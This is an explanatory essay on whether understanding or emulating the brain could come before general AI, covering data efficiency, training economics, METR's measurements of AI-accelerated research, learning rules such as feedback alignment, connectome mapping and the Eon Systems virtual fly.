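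For every token, a transformer computes how relevant each of the other available tokens is. One list of numbers, q, represents what a token is looking for, and another, k, represents what each token offers. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j* is

exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

In "The nurse thanked the driver because he had waited", the word "he" might score 3 with "driver" and 1 with "nurse". If these were the only two candidates, "driver" would get 88% of the attention, and most of the information the network mixed into "he" would come from "driver".

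The attention mechanism in transformers has little to do with attention in the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that it measures relationships between words and doesn't select information according to expectations or intentions. It also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons. In the mid-2010s, networks with internal loops, loosely modelled on the brain, seemed the best way to process language. Transformers, which have no internal sense of time, displaced them by removing the loops and processing the whole input at once.

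The prediction that neuroscience would become increasingly indispensable has therefore done badly so far. It appeared in the same year as the transformer, and most of the progress since has come from making transformers larger and training them better. Neuroscientists have borrowed a great deal from AI. Botvinick (2020) lists vision, hearing, movement, navigation and cognitive control among the systems that researchers have modelled with deep learning.

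### Could the record improve now that data is scarce?

The best reply on behalf of neuroscience is that conditions have changed. Developers had little use for data-efficient methods while text was plentiful. As they run short of text, the brain's methods may become much more useful, because the brain evolved to work with limited experience and about 20 watts of power. Neuroscientists also have better tools now, and the surveys of cell types that Marblestone relies on are recent.

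This reply is reasonable, but it explains only part of the record. Data and computing power were also scarce in the 1980s, when researchers developed convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning. They had good reason to want efficient methods, but they got only a few useful hints from biology. The lack of a clear theory slowed Sutton and Barto, and more animal experiments might not have supplied one.

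Gershman argues from cases like this that researchers can't read principles directly from data and need some idea of what to look for. In neuroscience, that idea has often come from other fields. Models of how the brain encodes signals, for example, drew on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Gershman recommends a more modest use of neuroscience, which Hassabis and colleagues also endorse, as a check on algorithms that engineers have already invented. If neuroscientists then find such an algorithm in the brain, that is a good sign that it is worth pursuing. This check could save AI companies a lot of wasted effort, but it can't supply new algorithms.

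According to Marblestone, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks that concepts from AI and psychology are inventions that may not match anything in the brain, and that researchers should start from the brain and develop a new vocabulary. If he is right, neuroscience's past contributions to AI are a poor guide to what it could offer, because most of the field has been looking for the wrong things. Marblestone would fund both approaches, but he expects the one that uses AI's concepts to work better.

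Byrnes's theory is at least specific enough to test. If it is right, the amygdala should contain groups of neurons that each learn to predict a particular innate response, and a detailed wiring map could show whether the necessary connections exist. Even without the map, engineers can give an artificial network the same arrangement of detectors and predictors and measure whether it learns from less data.

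## Must these gaps close before AI transforms research and the economy?

A model can need far more data than a person to learn a skill and still be worth training, because its developer teaches it each skill once and then runs as many copies as it has chips for. Patel makes this point in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A model can get through all the public code on the internet in months. Someone who had to read it all before they could program would be near retirement before they could do useful work, and could then work on only one project at a time.

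### When wasteful training pays

Suppose a company wants to teach a model to prepare a certain type of insurance report. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to fit Patel's account of how companies teach a model each skill:

- 300 experts each spend 500 hours writing examples and marking answers, at $100 an hour. This costs $15 million.
- The model makes 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, at $1 an attempt. This costs $10 million.
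- A person learns the same skill in 200 hours, at $50 an hour for their own pay and a share of a teacher's. This costs $10,000.

Teaching the model a skill costs $25 million, 2,500 times as much as teaching a person. Whether the model is cheaper overall depends on how many people would otherwise have to learn the skill.

| People who need the skill | Training the people | Training the model | Training a model that needs 100 times less |
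|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one firm's own procedure) | $200,000 | $25 million | $250,000 |
| 2,500 (a small speciality) | $25 million | $25 million | $250,000 |
| 100,000 (a common office task) | $1 billion | $25 million | $250,000 |

The data-inefficient method is 40 times cheaper than training people for the common task, so a more efficient model would add little to that saving. The same method is far too expensive for the firm's own procedure, but a model that needed 100 times less data would almost break even. Better data efficiency would therefore matter most in small specialities, and companies can automate a great deal of common work without it.

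The example leaves out the cost of running the model and assumes the model does the job as well as a person. It also treats each skill separately, but if learning one type of report makes the next one easier, the break-even point falls. Each new version of the model could reuse the experts' examples but would have to make its own attempts.

### Work that nobody can prepare for

Developers can't buy 10,000 examples of a situation that has happened only twice. Skills such as therapy and negotiation also leave few public records, because therapists don't publish their sessions and companies negotiate in private.

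Patel thinks this matters more in some jobs than in others. The work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough for older technology to take over much of it. Software engineers often face problems far from anything in a model's training. He would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026, largely because AI will make them more useful.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A student who does well after only 100 hours, he said, would probably have the better career. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person, but thought AI companies could earn enormous revenue even if their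 present methods stalled.

Opponents who change tactics are especially hard to prepare for. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating 971,000 human games and then practising for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A professional who kept losing to it could study its habits and try new tactics, but AlphaStar couldn't learn from those games because its weights were frozen. Salespeople and lawyers also face opponents who adapt.

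A language model can adapt better than AlphaStar because in-context learning lets it pick up a new tactic within a session. The objection is therefore strongest for jobs in which new experience builds up over months, such as managing a difficult client. Nobody has measured how much work is like that. Employers can also give the model the routine part of a job and a person the rest, so the economy could change a great deal while people are still needed for unfamiliar cases.

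### Can a slow learner do research?

For work that they can't train for in advance, AI companies are counting on automated researchers to solve data efficiency. OpenAI is aiming for a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

An AI system that learns slowly might still discover how to build one that learns quickly, though critics consider this plan circular. They argue that researchers constantly meet problems nobody has seen before, so a slow learner couldn't do the research. But evolution produced the human brain, an efficient learner, even though it learns nothing from an individual animal's experience except whether it leaves offspring. That took hundreds of millions of years, so the plan depends on whether AI systems can search much faster.

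AI systems have some advantages in research on these gaps. Much of the relevant knowledge is in papers and code that the models were trained on, and many experiments give a numerical result within hours. The NanoGPT Slowrun shows that data efficiency can be a well-defined target. An AI system could try thousands of changes to a small model and keep those that lowered its error. Scoring whether a model learns a profession as a trainee does would be much harder.

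Choosing a good experiment and judging its result also seem to be harder than running it. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a test in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This is direct evidence about open-ended research, but it covers only two cases, and companies have released stronger models since.

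Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that larger models are unlikely to make this kind of progress on their own, because current AI is good at prediction within an existing framework, while major advances replace the framework. In the 19th century, James Clerk Maxwell reduced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism to four equations. The equations implied that there were waves nobody had detected, and they eventually led to radio. A program trained on the measurements of the day might have predicted those measurements perfectly without discovering radio.

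This is a fair warning about science in general, but better data efficiency may not require a discovery like Maxwell's. The largest reductions so far in the amount of training text needed came from combining known methods and testing many settings, which AI systems can already help with. Reducing that amount by a further factor of thousands might require a different kind of idea.

Automating AI research is also different from building a system that is good at everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would follow soon after. He points out that the industry has narrowed its aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research. Systems that improve at these might stay much weaker at jobs whose results are slow or hard to check. But if they found a way to learn from fewer examples, it could help in those jobs, where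 few examples are available.

### How much has AI sped up AI research?

The best independent measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. By late 2025, according to METR (2026), AI was reducing the time some of the same programmers took by an estimated 18%, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimated reduction was only 4%. The true benefit may be larger, because the programmers and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment.

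People's own estimates are much higher. The median respondent in METR's May 2026 survey reported working three times as fast with AI tools and said their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew programmers had misjudged their gains before.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, measures something closer to automated research. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. The 26% is hard to interpret, because people still supervised that work and Anthropic had its own models rate who was leading it, but a rise that steep probably reflects a real change.

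In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. If the true pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times.

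Researchers at Anthropic got most of this help from AI assistants, not from systems working alone. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up by as much as its individual employees do.

Much faster coding can speed up research by far less. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the same work takes about 22 hours, an overall speedup of only 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, of METR, has analysed Anthropic's growing output of code with this sort of bottleneck in mind, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Faster coding also lets a company test more ideas, but it doesn't make good ideas more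 common.

METR's result surprised well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In its May 2026 review, METR said an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risks from automated research were very low.

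But outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed much of what METR had found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster. METR also says that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

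If METR is roughly right, models that still need vast amounts of data have already nearly doubled the pace of one leading company, so the gaps did not have to close first. But this doesn't show that the gaps are closing, because better training data can improve a model without making it a more efficient learner. Patel argues that better data drives most progress, since open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and rivals can copy a model's answers much more easily than its developer's training methods. AI may therefore be helping Anthropic produce training data faster without much changing how much data each new skill requires.

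### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Suppose that AI does all the research and that each doubling of its ability also doubles the speed of research. Further progress probably gets harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third just under 7. If each requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the last.

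Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to reality, and the example assumes that computing power for experiments keeps up. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. According to Infobae, it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. People still make the most important contributions at Anthropic, so the loop in the example doesn't exist yet.

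Anthropic said in its November 2026 prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A company has to warn investors about possible developments in a prospectus, and this development would also encourage some of them to buy, so the wording is weak evidence of how fast research is going. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably met the definition already.

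In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction of change in such forecasts from its speed and scale. The evidence from Anthropic is good on direction, since several measures rose together, but much weaker on whether the acceleration will continue.

### Would a new paradigm take long to find?

Even if today's language models can't close the gaps, a better design might arrive soon. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that people who think a new design is needed often conclude, without good reason, that general AI is far away.

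He estimates the delay with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came *t* years ago, the chance of another as important within *x* years is

x/(x + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so the formula gives a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance, or 3/(3 + 9), within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives an advance on that scale a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. He thinks these probabilities are, if anything, too low, because the field now has many more researchers and will have help from AI.

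The answer depends on how much has to change. Alexander lists the multi-layer perceptron, an early type of neural network, as a 1967 breakthrough. If general AI needed something that fundamental, the same formula would put the 25% point about 20 years away. He thinks a change that large is unlikely to be needed, because the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to run its methods on a computer.

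A more serious problem is that the formula predicts an advance as important as the transformer, but not what that advance will do. Alexander's list includes two more recent advances, training chatbots on human feedback (2022) and letting models reason at length before they answer (2024). These made models far more useful but did not give them the data efficiency of humans. Continual learning could likewise remain unsolved through several more breakthroughs.

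He also argues that companies have little reason to adopt new designs while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and scaling would continue from where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, and they now have the data centres. This argument assumes that the new design would suit the same hardware, and a method taken from the brain might not.

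Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is betting that there is a new architecture to find that would be as big a gain as the transformer, and he suggests that people use AI to look for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and takes this as an admission that larger models aren't enough. The AI companies also plan to use AI to search for such advances.

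METR's report has since led several forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although Patel has written more than almost anyone about how badly AI systems learn. Mowshowitz puts the chance that a system will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Because these forecasters are reacting to the same heavily redacted report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what the report contains.

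## Is neuroscience close to explaining how the brain learns?

To build AI that learns the way the brain does, engineers would need the brain's rules for changing synapses and its innate rewards, or enough data on its wiring and activity to work them out. Neuroscientists understand some learning rules in simple circuits, but they don't know how the many layers of the cortex learn together. Their maps of the brain's wiring are improving quickly, but recordings of its activity lag far behind.

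### How does a synapse know whether to change?

A vast number of synapses contribute to a dart throw, and when the dart misses, the brain has to change the ones that caused the miss. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

In a very small network, a signal x passes through a connection of strength w1 to a middle neuron, and then through a connection of strength w2 to the output. The output is w1 × w2 × x. Backpropagation changes the earlier connection by

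change in w1 = a × error × w2 × x

where *a* sets the speed of learning. The difficulty for a brain is w2. If w2 is negative, raising w1 lowers the output, so the rule needs w2 to get even the direction of the change right. A computer can look it up. A synapse is affected by the signals that reach it, the activity of its own neuron and the chemicals around it, but it has no known way to measure the strength of another synapse further along.

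Some known learning rules need only local information. In the 1990s, experimenters found that many synapses get stronger if they are active just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if they are active just after. A rule like this can link the sight of steam to the whistle of a kettle, but it does not depend on whether an action turned out well.

In the fruit fly's learning centre, synapses that carry a smell weaken if dopamine arrives at about the same time as the smell, and this changes whether the fly approaches the smell or avoids it. *The connectome of an insect brain*, which maps the 3,016 neurons of a fly larva's brain, found that the circuits with the most feedback loops involve the neurons leading into and out of this centre. Neuroscientists can work out a learning rule when the circuit is simple enough, and the fly can learn about a smell by changing a single layer of synapses.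 But in a network with many layers, a burst of dopamine doesn't identify which of a billion synapses helped.

Researchers have proposed several solutions to the harder problem. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if a fixed random number replaces w2 in the rule above. Suppose that x is 1, the correct output is 1, w1 starts at 0 and w2 at −0.1, the random number is 1, and *a* is 0.5. The first step raises w1 to 0.5, which makes the output slightly worse, at −0.05. But the middle neuron is now active, so the next step can also change w2, which rises to 0.16. The output rises to 0.17, then to 0.85 after one more step. Because w2 now has the same sign as the random number, the rule changes w1 in the right direction.

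This method, called feedback alignment, works well on handwritten digits. In tests by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues in 2018, it did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Versions that also train the feedback connections have since come much closer to matching backpropagation.

Another proposal is predictive coding, in which each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. Some neurons signal the difference between the prediction and the actual activity, and each synapse changes to reduce the difference nearest to it. Under certain conditions, this produces nearly the same changes as backpropagation. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to surprising input, but it isn't clear that they have the connections the theory requires.

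In a version of energy-based learning that Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, the network first settles into a stable pattern of activity. A weak push towards the correct answer then makes it settle into a slightly different pattern. Each synapse changes according to how the activity of its two neurons differed between the patterns. To learn this way, the brain would need to keep track of the first pattern while settling into the second, and nobody has shown that it does.

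Marblestone told Patel that the cortex might use a crude form of backpropagation that reaches through only a few layers, or a different algorithm altogether. The proposals are hard to tell apart because any of them could explain why an animal gets better with practice. A decisive experiment would have to measure changes in strength at many synapses while recording the signals that supposedly caused them. Current methods can follow only a tiny fraction of an animal's synapses in this way.

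A discovery in the hippocampus may matter more for data efficiency. In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues reported that a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus can start to respond to a particular place after a single strong burst of activity. The burst changes synapses that were active up to several seconds earlier or later. This could help explain how an animal remembers where it met a lion after one encounter. But nobody has shown that a similar rule lets the cortex learn a skill from a few examples.

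### How much of the brain have researchers mapped?

A complete wiring diagram could rule out some of these theories, because an error signal needs a path to the synapses it is supposed to change. To make such a diagram, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI programs trace the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes.

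The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain came out in October 2024. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a blog post on the history of this work, gives its size as 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. In September 2026 a team from Google, the Janelia Research Campus and several other institutions published a map of a male fly that also covers the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and seven microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. (International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives over 300 million connections, probably because of a different way of counting.)

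The most detailed map of a mammal's brain covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of neurons there while the mouse watched videos, then cut the same piece of brain into 25,000 slices. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that the work took more than 150 scientists seven years and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. The map, published in 2025, has 523 million synapses, but people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of its neurons.

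The table shows how far brain mapping has progressed. Most of the figures come from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord |
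| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

### Why isn't a map an explanation?

The roundworm *C. elegans* has had a published wiring diagram since 1986, but scientists still can't fully simulate the worm. Current models reproduce only some basic behaviours, such as crawling.

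Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, consider such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. A map shows how many synapses join two neurons, but two strong synapses may have more effect than ten weak ones. It also leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how a circuit behaves, so a hungry worm and a well-fed one could have identical maps but respond differently to the same food.

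For AI, the most important thing a brain map leaves out is how the connections change. Mapping destroys the brain, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something. Even knowing the exact strength of every connection would be somewhat like having a trained language model's weights without its training program. An engineer could run the model, but would have to work out the training method from other evidence.

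Maps are still useful for explaining how fixed circuits work. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two types of neuron in the fly's visual system that receive signals about small moving objects. Each type takes input from the cells that the other inhibits, which suggested a toggle switch, in which more activity on one side shuts down the other. The map also showed connections from neurons involved in aggression, so researchers predicted that an aggressive fly would use the switch, and experiments confirmed it. They could test this because there are genetic tools for turning chosen neurons on and off in flies.

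Explaining learning would also require long recordings of living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, fast enough to catch every spike. Researchers have recorded about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, but usually at only 1 to 30 measurements a second and for only minutes or hours. In mice, the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

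A group of 22 laboratories covered more of the mouse brain by combining recordings from many animals. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that the group recorded over 620,000 neurons in 279 brain regions while 139 mice turned a tiny wheel to move a shape on a screen. Activity related to the decision appeared throughout the brain, even in areas previously associated only with movement. The recordings give a good picture of where decisions happen, but they include an average of only about 4,500 of the 70 million neurons in each mouse's brain, so they can't show how the connections in any one brain changed as the mouse learned the task.

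### Has anyone emulated a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Its chief executive wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

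Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest project, which joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. Each keeps a running total of its incoming signals, which fades over time, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends touch and taste signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left". Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the visual activity shown in the video had little effect on what the fly did.

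*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script (clean if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. A team led by Bing Brunton at the University of Washington made a similar point by connecting a model of the roundworm's brain to a virtual fly body and using reinforcement learning to train the link between them until the fly walked. The result, reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence that the brain model is right. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted that the virtual fly was not a full copy.

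The brain model Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024, which had no body, is better evidence of progress. It predicted which neurons respond to particular tastes and touches, and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming. So researchers can learn a good deal about some innate behaviour from wiring alone. But Eon acknowledges that learning is largely missing from its fly. Eon's fly presumably could not learn to avoid a smell that comes with a shock, as a real fly can.

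Zanichelli and colleagues would call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. By this standard, nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with highly simplified neurons and without a real human wiring diagram.

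The main obstacle to simulating smaller brains is a lack of good data from living brains, not computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, about as much as four to seven of the best AI chips have, although moving data between the chips quickly enough is harder.

In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that Stanford University scientists plan to collect more data over five years and train a model of the human brain on it. It also noted doubts about whether the project is feasible or would be useful.

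### How much is AI speeding this up?

AI has helped most with tracing neurons. The researchers who mapped the worm bought a computer for the job in the early 1970s, but it was far too weak, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens, which took about a decade. Kyllmann and Keesey note that mapping the fly also took about a decade, although its nervous system has 400 times as many neurons and 7,000 times as many synapses.

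Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of fully mapping a neuron has also fallen, from $16,500 in the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, after inflation. That is a halving roughly every five years. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) projects a cost of about $1 a neuron by 2030. To reach that, the cost would have to halve about every nine months, far faster than it has so far.

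In 2023, the research charity Wellcome published an estimate of what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, while correcting the AI's tracing would cost $7–21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the corrections would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three working hours per neuron, and recommends aiming for a complete map within 10 to 15 years.

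The correction estimate may already be far too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing programs have cut important types of error at least tenfold, so correcting a cubic millimetre of mammal brain now costs about as much as imaging it. If this were true of a whole mouse brain, correction would cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions. But nobody has tested these programs on anything that large, and the biggest current projects cover 2–3% of a mouse brain.

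Other methods could reduce the work further. E11 Bio (2024) is developing a system that gives neurons distinctive combinations of proteins, so software can match two fragments of the same cell even if the thin branch between them is hard to see. Connectome-seq, described in Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*, labels each neuron with its own RNA code and finds pairs of codes that meet at a synapse. Its developers have mapped over 1,000 mouse neurons this way and hope to eventually map the whole brain. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) think a complete map of the mouse brain could soon be possible, but that a human one is much further off.

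AI has had less effect on the slower parts of the work. Even if tracing and correction were instant, Wellcome's 20 microscopes would still need five years to image a mouse brain, though more or faster microscopes would shorten that. Experiments on learning are harder to speed up, because a mouse may need weeks to learn a task however quickly a computer analyses the recordings. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI could help researchers design better experiments and test many more candidate learning rules in simulation, but they would still have to find out which rules the brain uses.

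## Could understanding or copying the brain come before general AI after all?

Neuroscientists don't yet know how the cortex learns, and nobody has faithfully copied any animal's brain. Whether either happens before general AI exists depends as much on the pace of AI research as on progress in neuroscience. The table lists four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What has to be true | Best evidence for it |
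|---|---|---|
| Borrowing: AI takes some ideas from the brain and still arrives first | Machine learning can reach general AI with only occasional help from biology | Engineers built today's leading systems this way |
| Brain-based AI: an account of how the brain learns becomes the basis of general AI | Current methods stall, machine learning doesn't find the missing piece first, and neuroscientists do | People learn a profession from a few worked cases, and nobody can explain how |
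| Emulation first: someone copies a brain before general AI exists | Scanning and modelling mature in time, and nobody turns the research into AI along the way | Complete maps of fly brains, and a falling cost per neuron |
| AI completes neuroscience: general AI arrives and then explains the brain | AI research moves faster than experiments on living brains | AI already does most of the tracing of neurons, while recordings of brain activity lag behind |

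Borrowing can lead to AI completing neuroscience, because an AI system built with a few ideas borrowed from the brain might later explain the rest of it. General AI doesn't have to wait for neuroscience in either case. Neuroscience comes first only in the brain-based AI and emulation-first scenarios.

Even if general AI is based on the brain, it will probably arrive before a copied brain, because whoever understands how the brain learns can use that method to build AI without waiting until someone can copy a person.

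### Why AI would probably come before a copy

An engineer who knows how the cortex learns can write a program that starts with random connections, then train it. The engineer can replace the eyes with a camera, leave out the control of breathing, and write ordinary code for parts that nobody understands yet. Copying a particular person requires getting many more parts right and reading that person's memories from a scan.

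*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) describes what the program for an emulated person might look like if its makers understood the brain. It would resemble an unusually complicated machine learning project, with readable learning algorithms and sensible names for the variables. A huge database from the scan would supply the person's beliefs, desires and experience. But anyone with this program could train a new mind from scratch without the database, so they wouldn't have to wait for the scan.

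Bostrom expected something similar in 2014. He wrote in The Conversation that the first emulations would probably be crude and produce a distorted, human-like mind, and that before researchers achieved even that, their work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI". He considered this undesirable because programmers could build neuromorphic AI without fully understanding it. Eth's *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence* notes that Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the three main routes to general AI.

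Byrnes reached the same view of the order in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) He says people who worry about this risk, himself included, have traditionally thought it would be good for emulation to come before general AI, because people would roughly know what they were getting. But they considered this unrealistic, because researchers would learn enough about the brain's algorithms along the way to build AI from them, and somebody presumably would.

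Even with a complete human connectome already on a hard drive, he lists several reasons why emulation could take years longer than brain-based AI:

- The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may be quite different from the way neurons run them. An AI developer can simply use the better way, but a copier would have to translate a person's memories into the new format, perhaps with losses.
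- An AI developer can use artificial substitutes for parts of the brain that are still a mystery.
- A copy may need information that the connectome leaves out, such as which genes are active in each cell.
- An adult's brain has adapted to a particular body and may work badly without it.

In his best case, the human connectome is finished before anyone understands the brain's algorithms. Emulation might then arrive at almost the same time as brain-based AI, and a very secretive project, with some luck, might have a few years in which only emulations existed. Later in 2023, he put that period at a couple of years at most, because published results would let anyone start experimenting.

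### Could someone copy a brain without understanding it?

Advocates of emulation can avoid this problem if copying the brain requires little understanding of it, as Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008. Byrnes quotes a version of this argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who says that evolution designed the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else in it. Someone copying the brain should therefore need to model only those parts. Hanson notes that artificial ears and eyes work without reproducing every detail of the originals.

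In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a published discussion, the researcher davidad makes a related argument from the speed of human reactions. People can react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much farther. The rest of the signal must therefore be electrical, which means it depends on the cell's outer membrane. Someone copying a brain could then ignore most of what happens inside the cell, but would have to measure the proteins in the membrane as well as the wiring. Davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle.

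Byrnes replies with examples of neurons that don't fit such tidy descriptions. When a mother breastfeeds, certain neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers could see what the cells did, but found no synapses or electrical junctions that could synchronise them, and needed another 20 years to explain the synchrony. In their 2008 model, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A wiring diagram alone would not have revealed this.

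Slow processes can matter too. A person who eats something unfamiliar and feels sick a few hours later may come to dislike it. In one part of the cortex, two chemical processes start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One ends about three hours after the taste, and the other about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find the data baffling.

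These examples show how hard it is to find out what a model lacks. The oxytocin researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, but someone copying an unknown circuit in the cortex might see only that the simulated person talks nonsense, with no clue which of many missing details is responsible. The examples don't show that thinking depends on equally strange mechanisms. An emulated person could do mathematics without being able to breastfeed or form food aversions.

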